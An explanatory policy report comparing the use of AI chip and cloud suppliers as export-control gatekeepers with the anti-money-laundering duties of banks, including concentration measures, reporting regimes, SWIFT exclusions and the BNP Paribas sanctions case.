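# Enforcing AI rules through the compute supply chain: a comparison with banks

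## Private firms as enforcers, and how concentration is measured

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train large models and then to run them. The leading models use thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) working together in a data centre. Very few companies can make these chips, and only one makes the most advanced machines that print them. Governments that want a say over who builds powerful AI have noticed this concentration. The United States in particular forbids suppliers to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain foreign buyers without permission, so the suppliers have to find out who their buyers are.

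Deputization is when the state places legal duties on private firms to check, report or refuse their customers on its behalf. Anti-money-laundering law has deputized banks in this way for decades. A private firm that can prevent another party's violation by refusing to supply goods or services is called a gatekeeper. The compute supply chain has far fewer gatekeepers than banking, which has a very large number. Some of those in the compute supply chain control a chokepoint, a step that others must pass through and cannot easily replace, so they can deny access. A government has fewer firms to watch at a chokepoint, but it also depends more on each of them, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more.

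### Why a state enlists third parties

The obvious alternative is to punish only the wrongdoer, but Huang's University of Chicago dissertation explains why a state cannot simply raise fines to save money on police. In theory, a fine above $1,000 should deter an offender who stands to gain $100 and has a one-in-ten chance of arrest. But some offenders cannot pay, and if small offences already carry the largest penalty, there is no further penalty to deter a worse one. Prison, the usual substitute for a fine, costs the state money. The state then has to catch more people, which is expensive, and a firm that already deals with the offender may be able to spot the offence sooner and at lower cost. Huang calls the result "cheap deterrence". The case for using firms is stronger across borders, because a chip buyer in another country may be outside the reach of a US court, while the seller usually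 is not.

States do not enlist every intermediary they could. Huang compares three companies whose dealings may have helped terrorists. The British bank HSBC paid a fine over weak monitoring and had to improve its checks on customers. Lafarge, a French cement maker, pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist organisations, accepted a $780 million penalty and agreed not to deal with specified parties. Google, whose video site YouTube carried terrorist content, won in the US Supreme Court in 2023 and took on no such duties.

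Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, offered a way to decide when enlistment makes sense. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He gave four conditions for it, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In plain words they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can practicably impose do not deter it.
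2. Private incentives to do the gatekeeping are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, since a firm that screens all its customers makes things harder for the honest ones too.

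Huang, summarising Kraakman, says a gatekeeper should already have an incentive to police its customers, because a willing gatekeeper needs less supervision. That may be true, but a firm with enough incentive needs no law to make it police them, so there is a case for legal liability only when the firm would rather make the sale.

A gatekeeper that "can and will" act must be both able and willing, and in practice a firm may be one without the other. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, contrasts traditional gatekeepers, such as auditors, with the large companies that US regulators now conscript as enforcers. Under a 2012 order of the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and Facebook could then hire a different one. By contrast, BP must audit the operators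 of offshore oil platforms, and American Express must monitor independent call centres. Such a company is usually a client of the firms it polices, or a partner they can't do without, so its threat to stop dealing with them can be devastating.

A maker of AI chips fits neither pattern neatly. Like the auditor, it is paid by the parties it has to check and loses a sale each time it refuses one, but its customers may be unable to buy elsewhere. The scarcity of alternatives largely determines whether the firm can stop a forbidden purchase, but it doesn't affect whether the firm is willing to.

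Even a gatekeeper that meets all four conditions might not be worth having. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the individuals and companies at fault deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would. It concludes that this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to show to a sceptical policymaker. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, where the state can usually act directly against the company and its managers. The state is less able to do this with foreign chip buyers, so the case for gatekeepers looks stronger there, though the cost still has to be worked out.

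### Refusing, reporting and verifying

A gatekeeper can have any of three duties. A duty to refuse means turning customers away, which takes little work if the test is simple, such as whether a name appears on a list. A duty to report means passing information to an authority, which then decides what to do; the firm may go on serving the customer in the meantime. A duty to verify means establishing who really owns the buyer, where the goods will end up, and what the buyer will do with them. Kraakman had rough equivalents, which Zittrain describes as the bouncer, the whistleblower and the chaperone. The bouncer refuses people who fail a simple test, the whistleblower alerts the authorities, and the chaperone monitors and influences a client through a long and close relationship.

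Verification is the most expensive duty, and the other two depend on it. For example, a list of forbidden names does little to stop a shell company registered last week.

Liability rules must also set how much fault to require, and a poorly chosen standard can discourage firms from checking. Zittrain illustrates this with two cases against early online services in the United States. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, which would be liable for a defamatory newsletter only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which bears more responsibility, because Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and screened what its users posted. Screening had exposed Prodigy to more liability, and the court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to become passive. Congress later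 overrode the decision. Strict liability, under which the gatekeeper pays even if it took every reasonable care, can instead push firms into refusing honest customers along with dishonest ones.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) makes a similar division from the state's point of view. It examines global networks for money and information in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Hubs form because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because a service often becomes more useful as more people join it. They are then hard to displace, since a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. A government with authority over a hub gains two powers. It can cut adversaries off from the hub or penalise their use of it, which the paper calls the *chokepoint effect*. It can also collect the information that passes through, which the paper calls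 the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few watchers can observe everyone. Private firms produce the chokepoint effect when they refuse service and the panopticon effect when they report.

Farrell and Newman add that location gives a state these powers only if the state also has legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had both, and could watch as well as exclude. In internet communications, the United States could watch but not exclude, because it had the jurisdiction and institutions to demand information from the hub companies but no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

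Farrell and Newman studied messages and data, and they mention global supply chains only to note that anecdotal evidence there pointed the same way. Applying their argument to chips needs some care, because a hardware supplier may have a great deal of power to exclude customers but rather little ability to observe them. A payment network sees every new payment, while a manufacturer that sells a machine or a designer that sells a chip may have no contact with the customer after the sale.

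### From lithography machine to rented chip

Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. It sells them to the handful of companies that manufacture advanced chips.

Some of those manufacturers are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry for AI is TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no foundry of its own, so it designs chips with specialised software and pays TSMC to make them. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits in stacks beside the processor and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory into one working unit.

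Nvidia sells its chips mostly to server makers and big cloud companies. The server makers install the chips in servers, which they sell to data-centre operators, businesses, universities and governments, either directly or through distributors and resellers. The hardware can change hands several times, and the original seller easily loses track of it. The chain ends with the compute provider, a cloud company or data-centre operator that rents out access to AI chips. Its customer might be an AI developer on another continent who never touches the hardware.

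*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this chain attracts policymakers. Large clusters of chips use so much power and space that outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can physically exclude someone from a chip. Officials can count chips and measure their computing power. And a small number of companies dominate key steps of production. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone who holds a copy can make another. In Zittrain's history, online gatekeeping worked while files passed through a central service, but newer file-sharing software removed the need for that service. Chip factories are harder to bypass, though Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

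The law makes these suppliers gatekeepers mostly through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Before shipping, the exporter must work out whether the combination of item, destination, buyer and intended use requires a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US technology without a licence; for many of them, BIS presumes it will refuse. The rules still apply after goods leave the United States, so someone who re-exports a controlled US chip from Singapore to China needs a licence just as the first seller would. Under the *foreign direct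 product rule*, US licensing can also cover an item that has never been in the United States, if a foreign factory made it directly from specified US technology or software, or with equipment derived from such technology. Different versions of the rule apply to different products, destinations and listed buyers. Since advanced chip factories rely on American tools, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a US licence. BIS decides whether to grant the licence, but the firm classifies the product, checks the buyer and holds back the shipment.

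### Counting the gatekeepers

How few firms hold a market is its concentration, and the standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If $s_i$ is the share of firm $i$, written as a fraction of the market, then

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A monopolist has a share of 1 and scores 10,000. If $n$ firms have equal shares, each contributes $1/n^2$, the sum is $1/n$, and the index is $10{,}000/n$, so ten thousand equal banks would score 1. Dividing 10,000 by any HHI therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal firms.

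For enforcement, the number of equal firms is a rough guide to how many other firms a refused customer can try, which is Kraakman's worry about market alternatives. Suppose every firm catches a forbidden customer 99 times out of 100, the customer can try each firm once, and the firms' mistakes are independent. The customer's chance of getting through is 1 percent with a single firm, about 7 percent with seven, 63 percent with a hundred, and nearly certain with ten thousand. Real firms share blacklists and make the same mistakes, so the true figures would differ, but the chance would still generally rise with the number of firms. The calculation also assumes that the single firm is trying to catch forbidden customers.

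Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures much of the supply chain on this one scale. The table lists the steps relevant to compute, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
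| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | not given | – |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | 92% (Taiwan) | not given | – |

Cloud is the only step here below the 1,800 threshold, and the hardware steps behind it are clearly more concentrated. But concentration does not rise quite as steadily from the cloud back towards raw materials as Akimitsu describes. Cobalt refining, at 6,241, is less concentrated than packaging or lithography.

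The table comes from a single-author preprint dated August 2026, and several of its figures rest on very few numbers. The packaging score is just the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. If the real share were 80 percent, the index would be between 6,400 and 6,800, still equivalent to only about one and a half equal firms, so the conclusion would hold despite a fairly large error. The memory score is consistent with the suppliers' shares, since 57, 22 and 21 percent produce exactly 4,174. The table gives no index for AI chips, but it must be between 7,396 and 7,592, because a firm with 86 percent contributes 7,396 and the rest of the market can add at most 196. That is equivalent to about 1.3 equal firms, close to the figure for packaging.

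The cloud figure is less certain. Shares of 29, 20 and 13 percent give exactly 1,410 without counting any smaller provider, and Akimitsu by convention leaves out small participants that a source reports only as a group. If those are the underlying shares, and no other provider is bigger than the third, the true index could be as high as about 1,890, equivalent to a little over five equal firms. "About seven" is therefore best read as an upper estimate. The shares also measure revenue, as a proxy for installed computing capacity. Cloud revenue includes storage and ordinary business software running on ordinary processors, and it leaves out companies that keep their AI chips for their own use. A count of rentable AI chips could give a quite different result.

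Akimitsu's tables include both country shares and firm shares, which measure different things. The 92 percent share of leading-edge manufacturing is Taiwan's, not TSMC's. Akimitsu labels it a 2025 figure but credits it to a 2021 report, so it may well be out of date. The two kinds of share can differ widely. For developers of leading AI models, the index is near 500 when he counts firms and above 5,000 when he counts countries. For minerals he counts only countries. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, which gives a score of 9,804 but doesn't show how many Chinese companies produce it. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Farrell observes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now faces other powers with chokepoints of their own.

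Gallium also shows that the leverage in a chokepoint comes far more from the power to withhold an input, which export licences regulate, than from the power to overcharge for it. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by $\theta$ percent. Here $\theta = px/C$ is the input's share of the product's cost, where $p$ is the input's price, $x$ is the quantity the product needs, and $C$ is what the product costs to make. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so the chip's buyer would hardly notice even a steep rise in gallium's price, but losing gallium altogether stops production.

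The HHI cannot capture that difference. A high score shows that a firm has few rivals at present, but not that it is irreplaceable. Akimitsu also gives no HHI figure for the server makers, distributors and resellers that handle the chips on their way to the data centre.

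## Banks under anti-money-laundering rules

The United States has about 8,500 deposit-taking institutions, counting both banks and credit unions. The number of federally insured commercial banks and savings institutions fell from 4,336 at the end of 2025 (FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*) to 4,238 in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026) and 4,205 in the third (Protos, *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*, 2026). Mergers are the main recent reason for the fall. In the second quarter, 36 institutions merged into other banks and only four opened (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). There are also 4,250 federally insured credit unions, which are cooperatives that take deposits from their members and lend to them (NCUA's *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary*, 2026).

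Reporting duties extend far beyond banks. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that collects reports under anti-money-laundering law. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists a total of about 335,000 registered financial institutions and other filers, including money transmitters, casinos and dealers in precious metals. Many of them have lighter duties than a bank, so the total overstates the number of full gatekeepers.

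The world probably has tens of thousands of banks, though this is an inference rather than a count. The Egmont Group, a network of the national offices that receive banks' reports, has 182 members, roughly one per country or territory. If the jurisdictions of the 181 members outside the United States averaged 64 banks and credit unions each, the world total would pass 20,000.

The number of institutions also makes the system look more dispersed than it is. In FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), the ten largest filers account for about 48 percent of all suspicious activity reports. The concentration index is lowest if those ten have equal shares, so for these reports

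$$\text{HHI} \geq 10{,}000 \times \frac{0.48^2}{10} \approx 230$$

That is equivalent to at most 43 equal filers. Filing is still far less concentrated than the cloud market, let alone the chip market, but 43 is far fewer than thousands. The smaller number matters more to someone who reads the reports, because they deal mostly with a few dozen big institutions. The full count matters when a launderer is looking for one careless bank, since any of them could be chosen and a small one may be enough.

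### One account, from opening to report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the duties of US banks as a possible model for cloud companies. Suppose a small import company, half owned by a second company, applies for a bank account. The bank must first identify its customer by confirming that the company exists and that the people opening the account are who they claim to be.

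The bank then has to find the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control the company. FinCEN's definition, from a rule on companies' own disclosures, covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly. A person with 60 percent of the second company indirectly owns 30 percent of the importer, and therefore counts.

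Chains of shell companies make this step difficult. Egan and Heim expected some help from a federal scheme requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN from January 2024. But FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026), FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported, and foreign entities may be able to avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States. Banks still have to identify owners themselves. Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN is preparing a new rule on how they must do it.

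Next the bank rates the customer's risk. The importer would get a higher rating if it had links to certain countries, such as those on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the standards behind national anti-money-laundering laws. A high rating leads to *enhanced due diligence*, in which the bank asks more questions, requests more documents and watches the customer more closely.

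Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for activity that doesn't fit. Say the importer begins to receive large payments from people with no visible connection to its trade, and sends the money abroad on the same day. A member of staff looks into it and may ask the company for an explanation. The bank must file a *suspicious activity report* if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things:

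1. They involve money laundering or another crime.
2. Someone designed them to evade the reporting rules.
3. They have no apparent lawful purpose, or are out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The words "has reason to suspect" mean that a bank can't escape the duty by overlooking evidence it already had.

The report goes to FinCEN, the American *financial intelligence unit*, the national office that receives such reports and makes them available to investigators. The bank may not tell the importer that it has filed one. But it can discuss the underlying transactions, as five US agencies confirmed in a joint statement of September 2026 (described in National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication*, 2026). Filing a report does not by itself close the account.

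In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also received 21.5 million *currency transaction reports*, which institutions file whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect anything.

### Fifteen years of weak compliance

The cash report is the older duty, dating from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and for about fifteen years many banks neglected it with little consequence. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a review by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the Treasury had collected only about $800,000 in civil penalties from seven institutions by the end of 1984. The Treasury had handed most of the supervision to other agencies, some of which sent it no reports on their work. A senior Treasury official told Congress in 1980 that examiners had missed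 serious violations at a number of banks.

Examining banks individually had worked badly. The Treasury uncovered the problem in Massachusetts by comparing the cash that banks had reported with the cash building up at the regional Federal Reserve Bank, where many banks send their surplus. A 1982 investigation found a mismatch in the state, which led the Justice Department to investigate its banks (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

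Bank of Boston pleaded guilty in February 1985 to criminal violations of the Act, and paid $500,000. GAO's monthly figures show what followed.

| Month in 1985 | Cash reports received | Civil penalties that month |
|---|---|---|
| February | 63,000 | none |
| April | 127,000 | none |
| June | 160,000 | $1,185,000 |
| August | 184,000 | $2,250,000 |
| October | 188,000 | $269,750 |
| December | 255,000 | $547,890 |

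The Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986) gives similar figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which processed the reports. The number of reports rose from 68,218 in January 1985 to more than 270,000 a month about a year later.

Treasury and IRS officials believed that enforcement had caused the rise, though GAO did not try to prove it. The timing supports the officials, since reports doubled between February and April, before the Treasury had imposed any of that year's civil penalties. That first jump looks like a response to one well-publicised conviction. The later increase is harder to attribute, because by December the Treasury had also penalised eleven institutions and opened reviews of 76, most of which had come forward voluntarily.

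The banks had always been able to report large cash deposits, but they had little reason to. If their cash business was steady, and if the law had always required all the extra reports they filed after the conviction, then before it they were filing about a quarter of the required reports. The true share may have been higher, since frightened banks probably also filed some unnecessary reports.

The government was not prepared for the number of reports it received. The IRS centre in Detroit could process about 60,000 cash reports a month, and its backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. By then, investigators searching the database could not see any reports received after the previous October. The centre cleared the backlog in May 1986 with the help of temporary staff and contractors.

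### Splitting transactions

A reporting threshold spares banks from reporting every small deposit, and customers know where it is. A customer with something to hide can split a large sum into several deposits below the threshold, a practice called *structuring*. This takes some extra time, but a report might lead to an investigation, so the people the rule is meant to identify have the most reason to avoid being reported. Honest customers mostly don't bother, so the government receives many reports about them.

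It was unclear at first whether structuring was even illegal. GAO noted that one federal appeals court had upheld convictions for it, while two others had overturned them. Congress settled the matter in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made structuring a crime and also obliged banks to set up compliance programmes, as Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net* recounts. (Egan and Heim date the offence to the Patriot Act of 2001, but this is too late. Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989) announced that the Treasury had added a definition of the term to its rules.)

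As further defences, banks must now add together a customer's cash transactions over a day and report suspicious patterns below $10,000. The second requirement is more useful, because a pattern of deposits just under the threshold is itself suspicious. In the 2023 fiscal year, about 1.3 million of the 4.6 million suspicious activity reports mentioned structuring. Some of these customers were presumably shopkeepers whose takings happened to fall near the threshold.

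Both defences work best when all the deposits are at the same bank. If a customer uses several banks, each sees only part of the pattern. US law lets institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered to do so in the 2025 fiscal year. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing.

### The costs of many gatekeepers

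A bank protects itself by turning a customer away, but the customer can apply to another bank. That bank may never learn of the first one's suspicions, partly because the law keeps suspicious activity reports secret. When someone is already under investigation, FinCEN can ask institutions whether they have dealt with that person. In the 2025 fiscal year it asked 13,887 institutions about 6,883 names and got 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per name. The responses don't prove wrongdoing, and several may come from one institution, but they suggest that suspects often use more than one institution.

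Supervisors also have too many banks to watch closely. In 1985 three agencies examined 6,727 financial institutions and found at least one violation at 1,103, about one in six. GAO could not work out the equivalent figures for four other agencies. Supervisors therefore have to choose where to look and hope that penalties deter everyone else, as in the Bank of Boston case. FinCEN's review for the 2025 fiscal year lists only three civil penalties, against TD Bank, the security company Brink's and a California casino, totaling more than $1.3 billion. The Federal Reserve's proposed rule of July 2026 would make supervision more selective by concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures and giving less attention to isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

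Every bank also needs its own compliance staff, software and training, so thousands of small institutions each pay for much the same work. Much of this cost is the same whatever the bank's size, which makes it higher per customer at a small bank. For example, a hypothetical compliance programme with a fixed cost of $500,000 would cost $50 per customer at a bank with 10,000 customers and 50 cents per customer at a bank with a million.

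Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. By these figures, institutions spend nearly 180 times the 2024 budget of FinCEN, the government's lead agency, which was $229 million. The deterrence that Huang calls cheap is therefore cheap mainly for the government, because financial institutions bear most of the cost.

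Banks also have a reason to report too much. A bank that misses a launderer may face a heavy penalty, while one that reports an innocent customer usually loses only the time it took to write the report. Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare and failing to file a necessary one costs $1 million. The bank should file whenever it sees more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that the report is necessary. If thousands of banks reason this way, the government receives large numbers of reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

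The extent of defensive reporting is hard to measure. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that banks filed 55 percent more suspicious activity reports after the Patriot Act than the earlier trend predicted. The increase could reflect defensive reporting, but it could also mean that the law led banks to find more activity to report.

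Investigators do use the reports. FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year, and 91 percent of about 1,400 users surveyed found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show. In 88.6 percent of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a report. The system seems to be much better for looking up known suspects than for finding new ones. It can hold many useless reports and still serve that purpose, because nobody has to read them all. Investigators in the 1980s lacked this advantage because they had to wait for paper forms to be entered into a computer.

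The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the evidence shows no net benefit and wants Congress to repeal the reporting requirements. FinCEN's figures don't refute that, because they measure how often investigators use the reports, not how many cases would have failed without them. But heavy use by investigators makes it unlikely that the reports are worthless.

### When one bank refuses

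Spreading enforcement across many banks also has advantages. If one bank stopped checking its customers, the government could punish it and the rest of the system would continue. The ten largest filers each send, on average, under 5 percent of suspicious activity reports. No ordinary bank can therefore credibly threaten to halt enforcement unless the government relaxes the rules. The few banks and networks that carry dollar payments across borders could make such a threat more credibly.

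The customer also benefits, because a business that one bank wrongly rejects can apply to another. If ten banks each wrongly refused half of all honest applicants, and did so independently, only about one honest applicant in a thousand would be refused by all ten. But if the banks all refused the same half, because they distrust the same kind of business, those applicants would be refused everywhere, however many banks there were.

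Banks have several reasons to distrust the same customers. They receive the same warnings from FinCEN about suspicious patterns, and they apply closer scrutiny to the same countries when FATF lists them. If the extra checks cost more than a typical customer in some category brings in, every bank can decide to drop that category without consulting the others. Regulators can also push banks to drop customers. In the United States, concern about this led to an executive order on fair access to banking. Federal banking agencies also adopted final rules that forbid the agencies to require or encourage banks to drop customers over their political views, protected speech or lawful but disfavoured business. These measures are evidence that policymakers took the danger seriously, but they don't establish how often banks have dropped whole categories of customer. They also restrain only the regulators,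 so a bank may still decide that a category is not worth the expense.

Shared suspicion has some value for enforcement, because it stops a launderer from trying banks until one makes a mistake. But it probably hurts innocent customers more than launderers. A launderer whom banks reject as a money transmitter can come back with a new company that claims to import furniture, while a real money transmitter has to apply as one, and the next bank is likely to have the same worries. The transmitter may not learn what those worries are, since some banks have told rejected customers almost nothing for fear of revealing a report. The joint statement of September 2026 makes clear that banks can say more, which should at least help an honest customer correct a mistake before applying again.

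## Dollar clearing and SWIFT, the narrow part of the banking system

A launderer can open an account at any of thousands of banks, but money that has to cross a border in dollars will probably pass through a much smaller group. Most banks cannot directly pay a bank in another country, so they rely on correspondent banking. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) defines this as an arrangement in which one bank, the correspondent, holds deposits owned by other banks, the respondents, and provides them with payment services. For dollars, the correspondent is usually in the United States.

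### A payment from Peru to Kenya

Suppose a Peruvian importer owes a Kenyan tea exporter $100,000. The importer's bank keeps a dollar account at one New York bank, and the exporter's bank keeps one at another. The payment then takes five steps:

1. The Peruvian bank takes $100,000 from the importer's account and sends an instruction to its New York correspondent through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks (and now writes its name Swift).
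2. The correspondent checks the names in the instruction against US sanctions lists, then takes $100,000 from the Peruvian bank's account.
3. It pays the second New York bank through CHIPS, the main private system for *clearing* dollars, which means working out what banks owe each other and settling it.
4. The second New York bank makes its own checks, adds $100,000 to the Kenyan bank's account and notifies it through Swift.
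5. The Kenyan bank checks the payment again and credits the exporter.

The dollars stay in New York, and only the bank that owns them changes. Swift moves no money. If both foreign banks used the same correspondent, it could adjust their two accounts. A bank with no New York account would have to go through a larger bank that had one. A bank in London can move dollars between two of its own customers without involving New York, but banks that owe each other dollars generally end up settling in the United States.

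Each bank in the chain repeats much the same checks, and *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025) lists this repetition among the reasons such payments are slow and expensive. The repetition helps enforcement somewhat, because another bank can still stop a payment that a careless bank in Lima lets through. But the New York banks have never met the importer. They see only the information in the payment message, and they rely on the respondent to have identified its customer properly.

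The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Participants* lists 43 entries as of April 2026, but Wells Fargo appears twice, so CHIPS has 42 participants. *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) gives the same number, down from 52 in 2011. Together, the participants cleared an average of $2.01 trillion a day in 2025. Swift connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, according to its *Who we are*.

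This part of the banking system looks more concentrated if one counts the shared systems rather than the institutions that use them. If the 42 CHIPS participants had equal shares, their HHI would be 238. The real figure must be higher, but it could be well below the 1,410 that Akimitsu gives for cloud computing. Yet all 42 share one clearing system, and the 11,500 institutions on SWIFT share one messaging network. The alternative for clearing large dollar payments inside the United States is Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.

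The US government's leverage comes from where these banks operate and doesn't depend on any of them being irreplaceable. Of the 42 participants, 23 are based outside the United States, including four in China, but each must have a US office and answers to American supervisors for what that office does.

### Who gave Swift its orders

The United States first used Swift to collect information. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on Swift, which kept a copy of its messages at a data centre in Virginia. Swift complied without challenging them in court, but it negotiated limits. The Treasury could search only in connection with terrorism investigations, and outside auditors reviewed the searches. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. Swift later opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer went to Virginia, and since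 2010 an agreement between the European Union and the United States has governed access. US officials say the programme has produced many leads, but outsiders can't easily check this because most of the cases are secret.

The first large exclusion came in March 2012, when the EU barred messaging companies from serving Iranian banks it had sanctioned. Swift cut off about 30 of them, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Swift's chief executive called disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" and said the EU's decision had forced Swift to take it (Swift, 2012). Members of the US Congress were also pushing for a law to penalise Swift if it kept serving the banks, so the EU order was probably not the only pressure.

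Swift reconnected most of the Iranian banks in 2016, after a nuclear agreement lifted the European sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, restored its own sanctions and warned that it could penalise Swift. This time the EU had not ordered Swift to disconnect any banks, and had even updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions. Swift nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November, citing the stability of the wider financial system.

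That episode is hard to reconcile with Swift's stated policy, which is that Swift has no authority to make sanctions decisions, cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow, and must obey EU law as a Belgian company. The policy fits what happened in 2012, but in 2018 Swift had to choose between two governments and sided with the one that could cut its member banks off from the dollar.

The 2022 orders came from the EU again, in consultation with the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. Swift disconnected seven Russian entities and their Russian subsidiaries on 12 March, ten days after telling its customers to expect the change (Swift 2022). The EU added more banks in June, including Sberbank, the largest in Russia. This was the duty to refuse in its simplest form, because the EU chose the names and Swift did not have to investigate. A notice to customers from Swift (2022) listed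 the matching identifier codes.

The effect of disconnection alone is hard to measure. Iran's crude oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but in the same period the EU banned imports of Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Russia recorded its largest ever trade and income surplus in 2022, when energy prices were high and the EU had left Gazprombank connected so that European customers could pay for gas.

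A later American measure seems to have had more effect on payments to and from Russia. In December 2023 the United States threatened to restrict or close the dollar accounts of foreign banks that helped to finance Russia's war industry. Many banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates then began to delay or refuse Russian payments, even for ordinary goods, although they kept their access to Swift throughout. Banks have no comparable substitute for a dollar account, whereas a bank that loses Swift is seriously inconvenienced but can send payment instructions in other ways.

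### The BNP Paribas case

The case against BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, had already shown what that threat could do. Between 2004 and 2012, the bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties under US sanctions, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. About $6.4 billion of this was for Sudan. The bank removed references to sanctioned parties from payment messages and routed Sudanese payments through other banks to disguise their origin.

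A senior compliance officer at BNP Paribas warned colleagues in 2005 that the arrangement with the other banks was a way around the US embargo, but the bank continued. The governor of France's central bank said in 2014 that the transactions had complied with French and European rules. They broke American law because the dollars passed through New York.

The bank pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay $8.97 billion, slightly more than the total it had moved. If it earned 1 percent on those transfers, the penalty was about a hundred times its gain.

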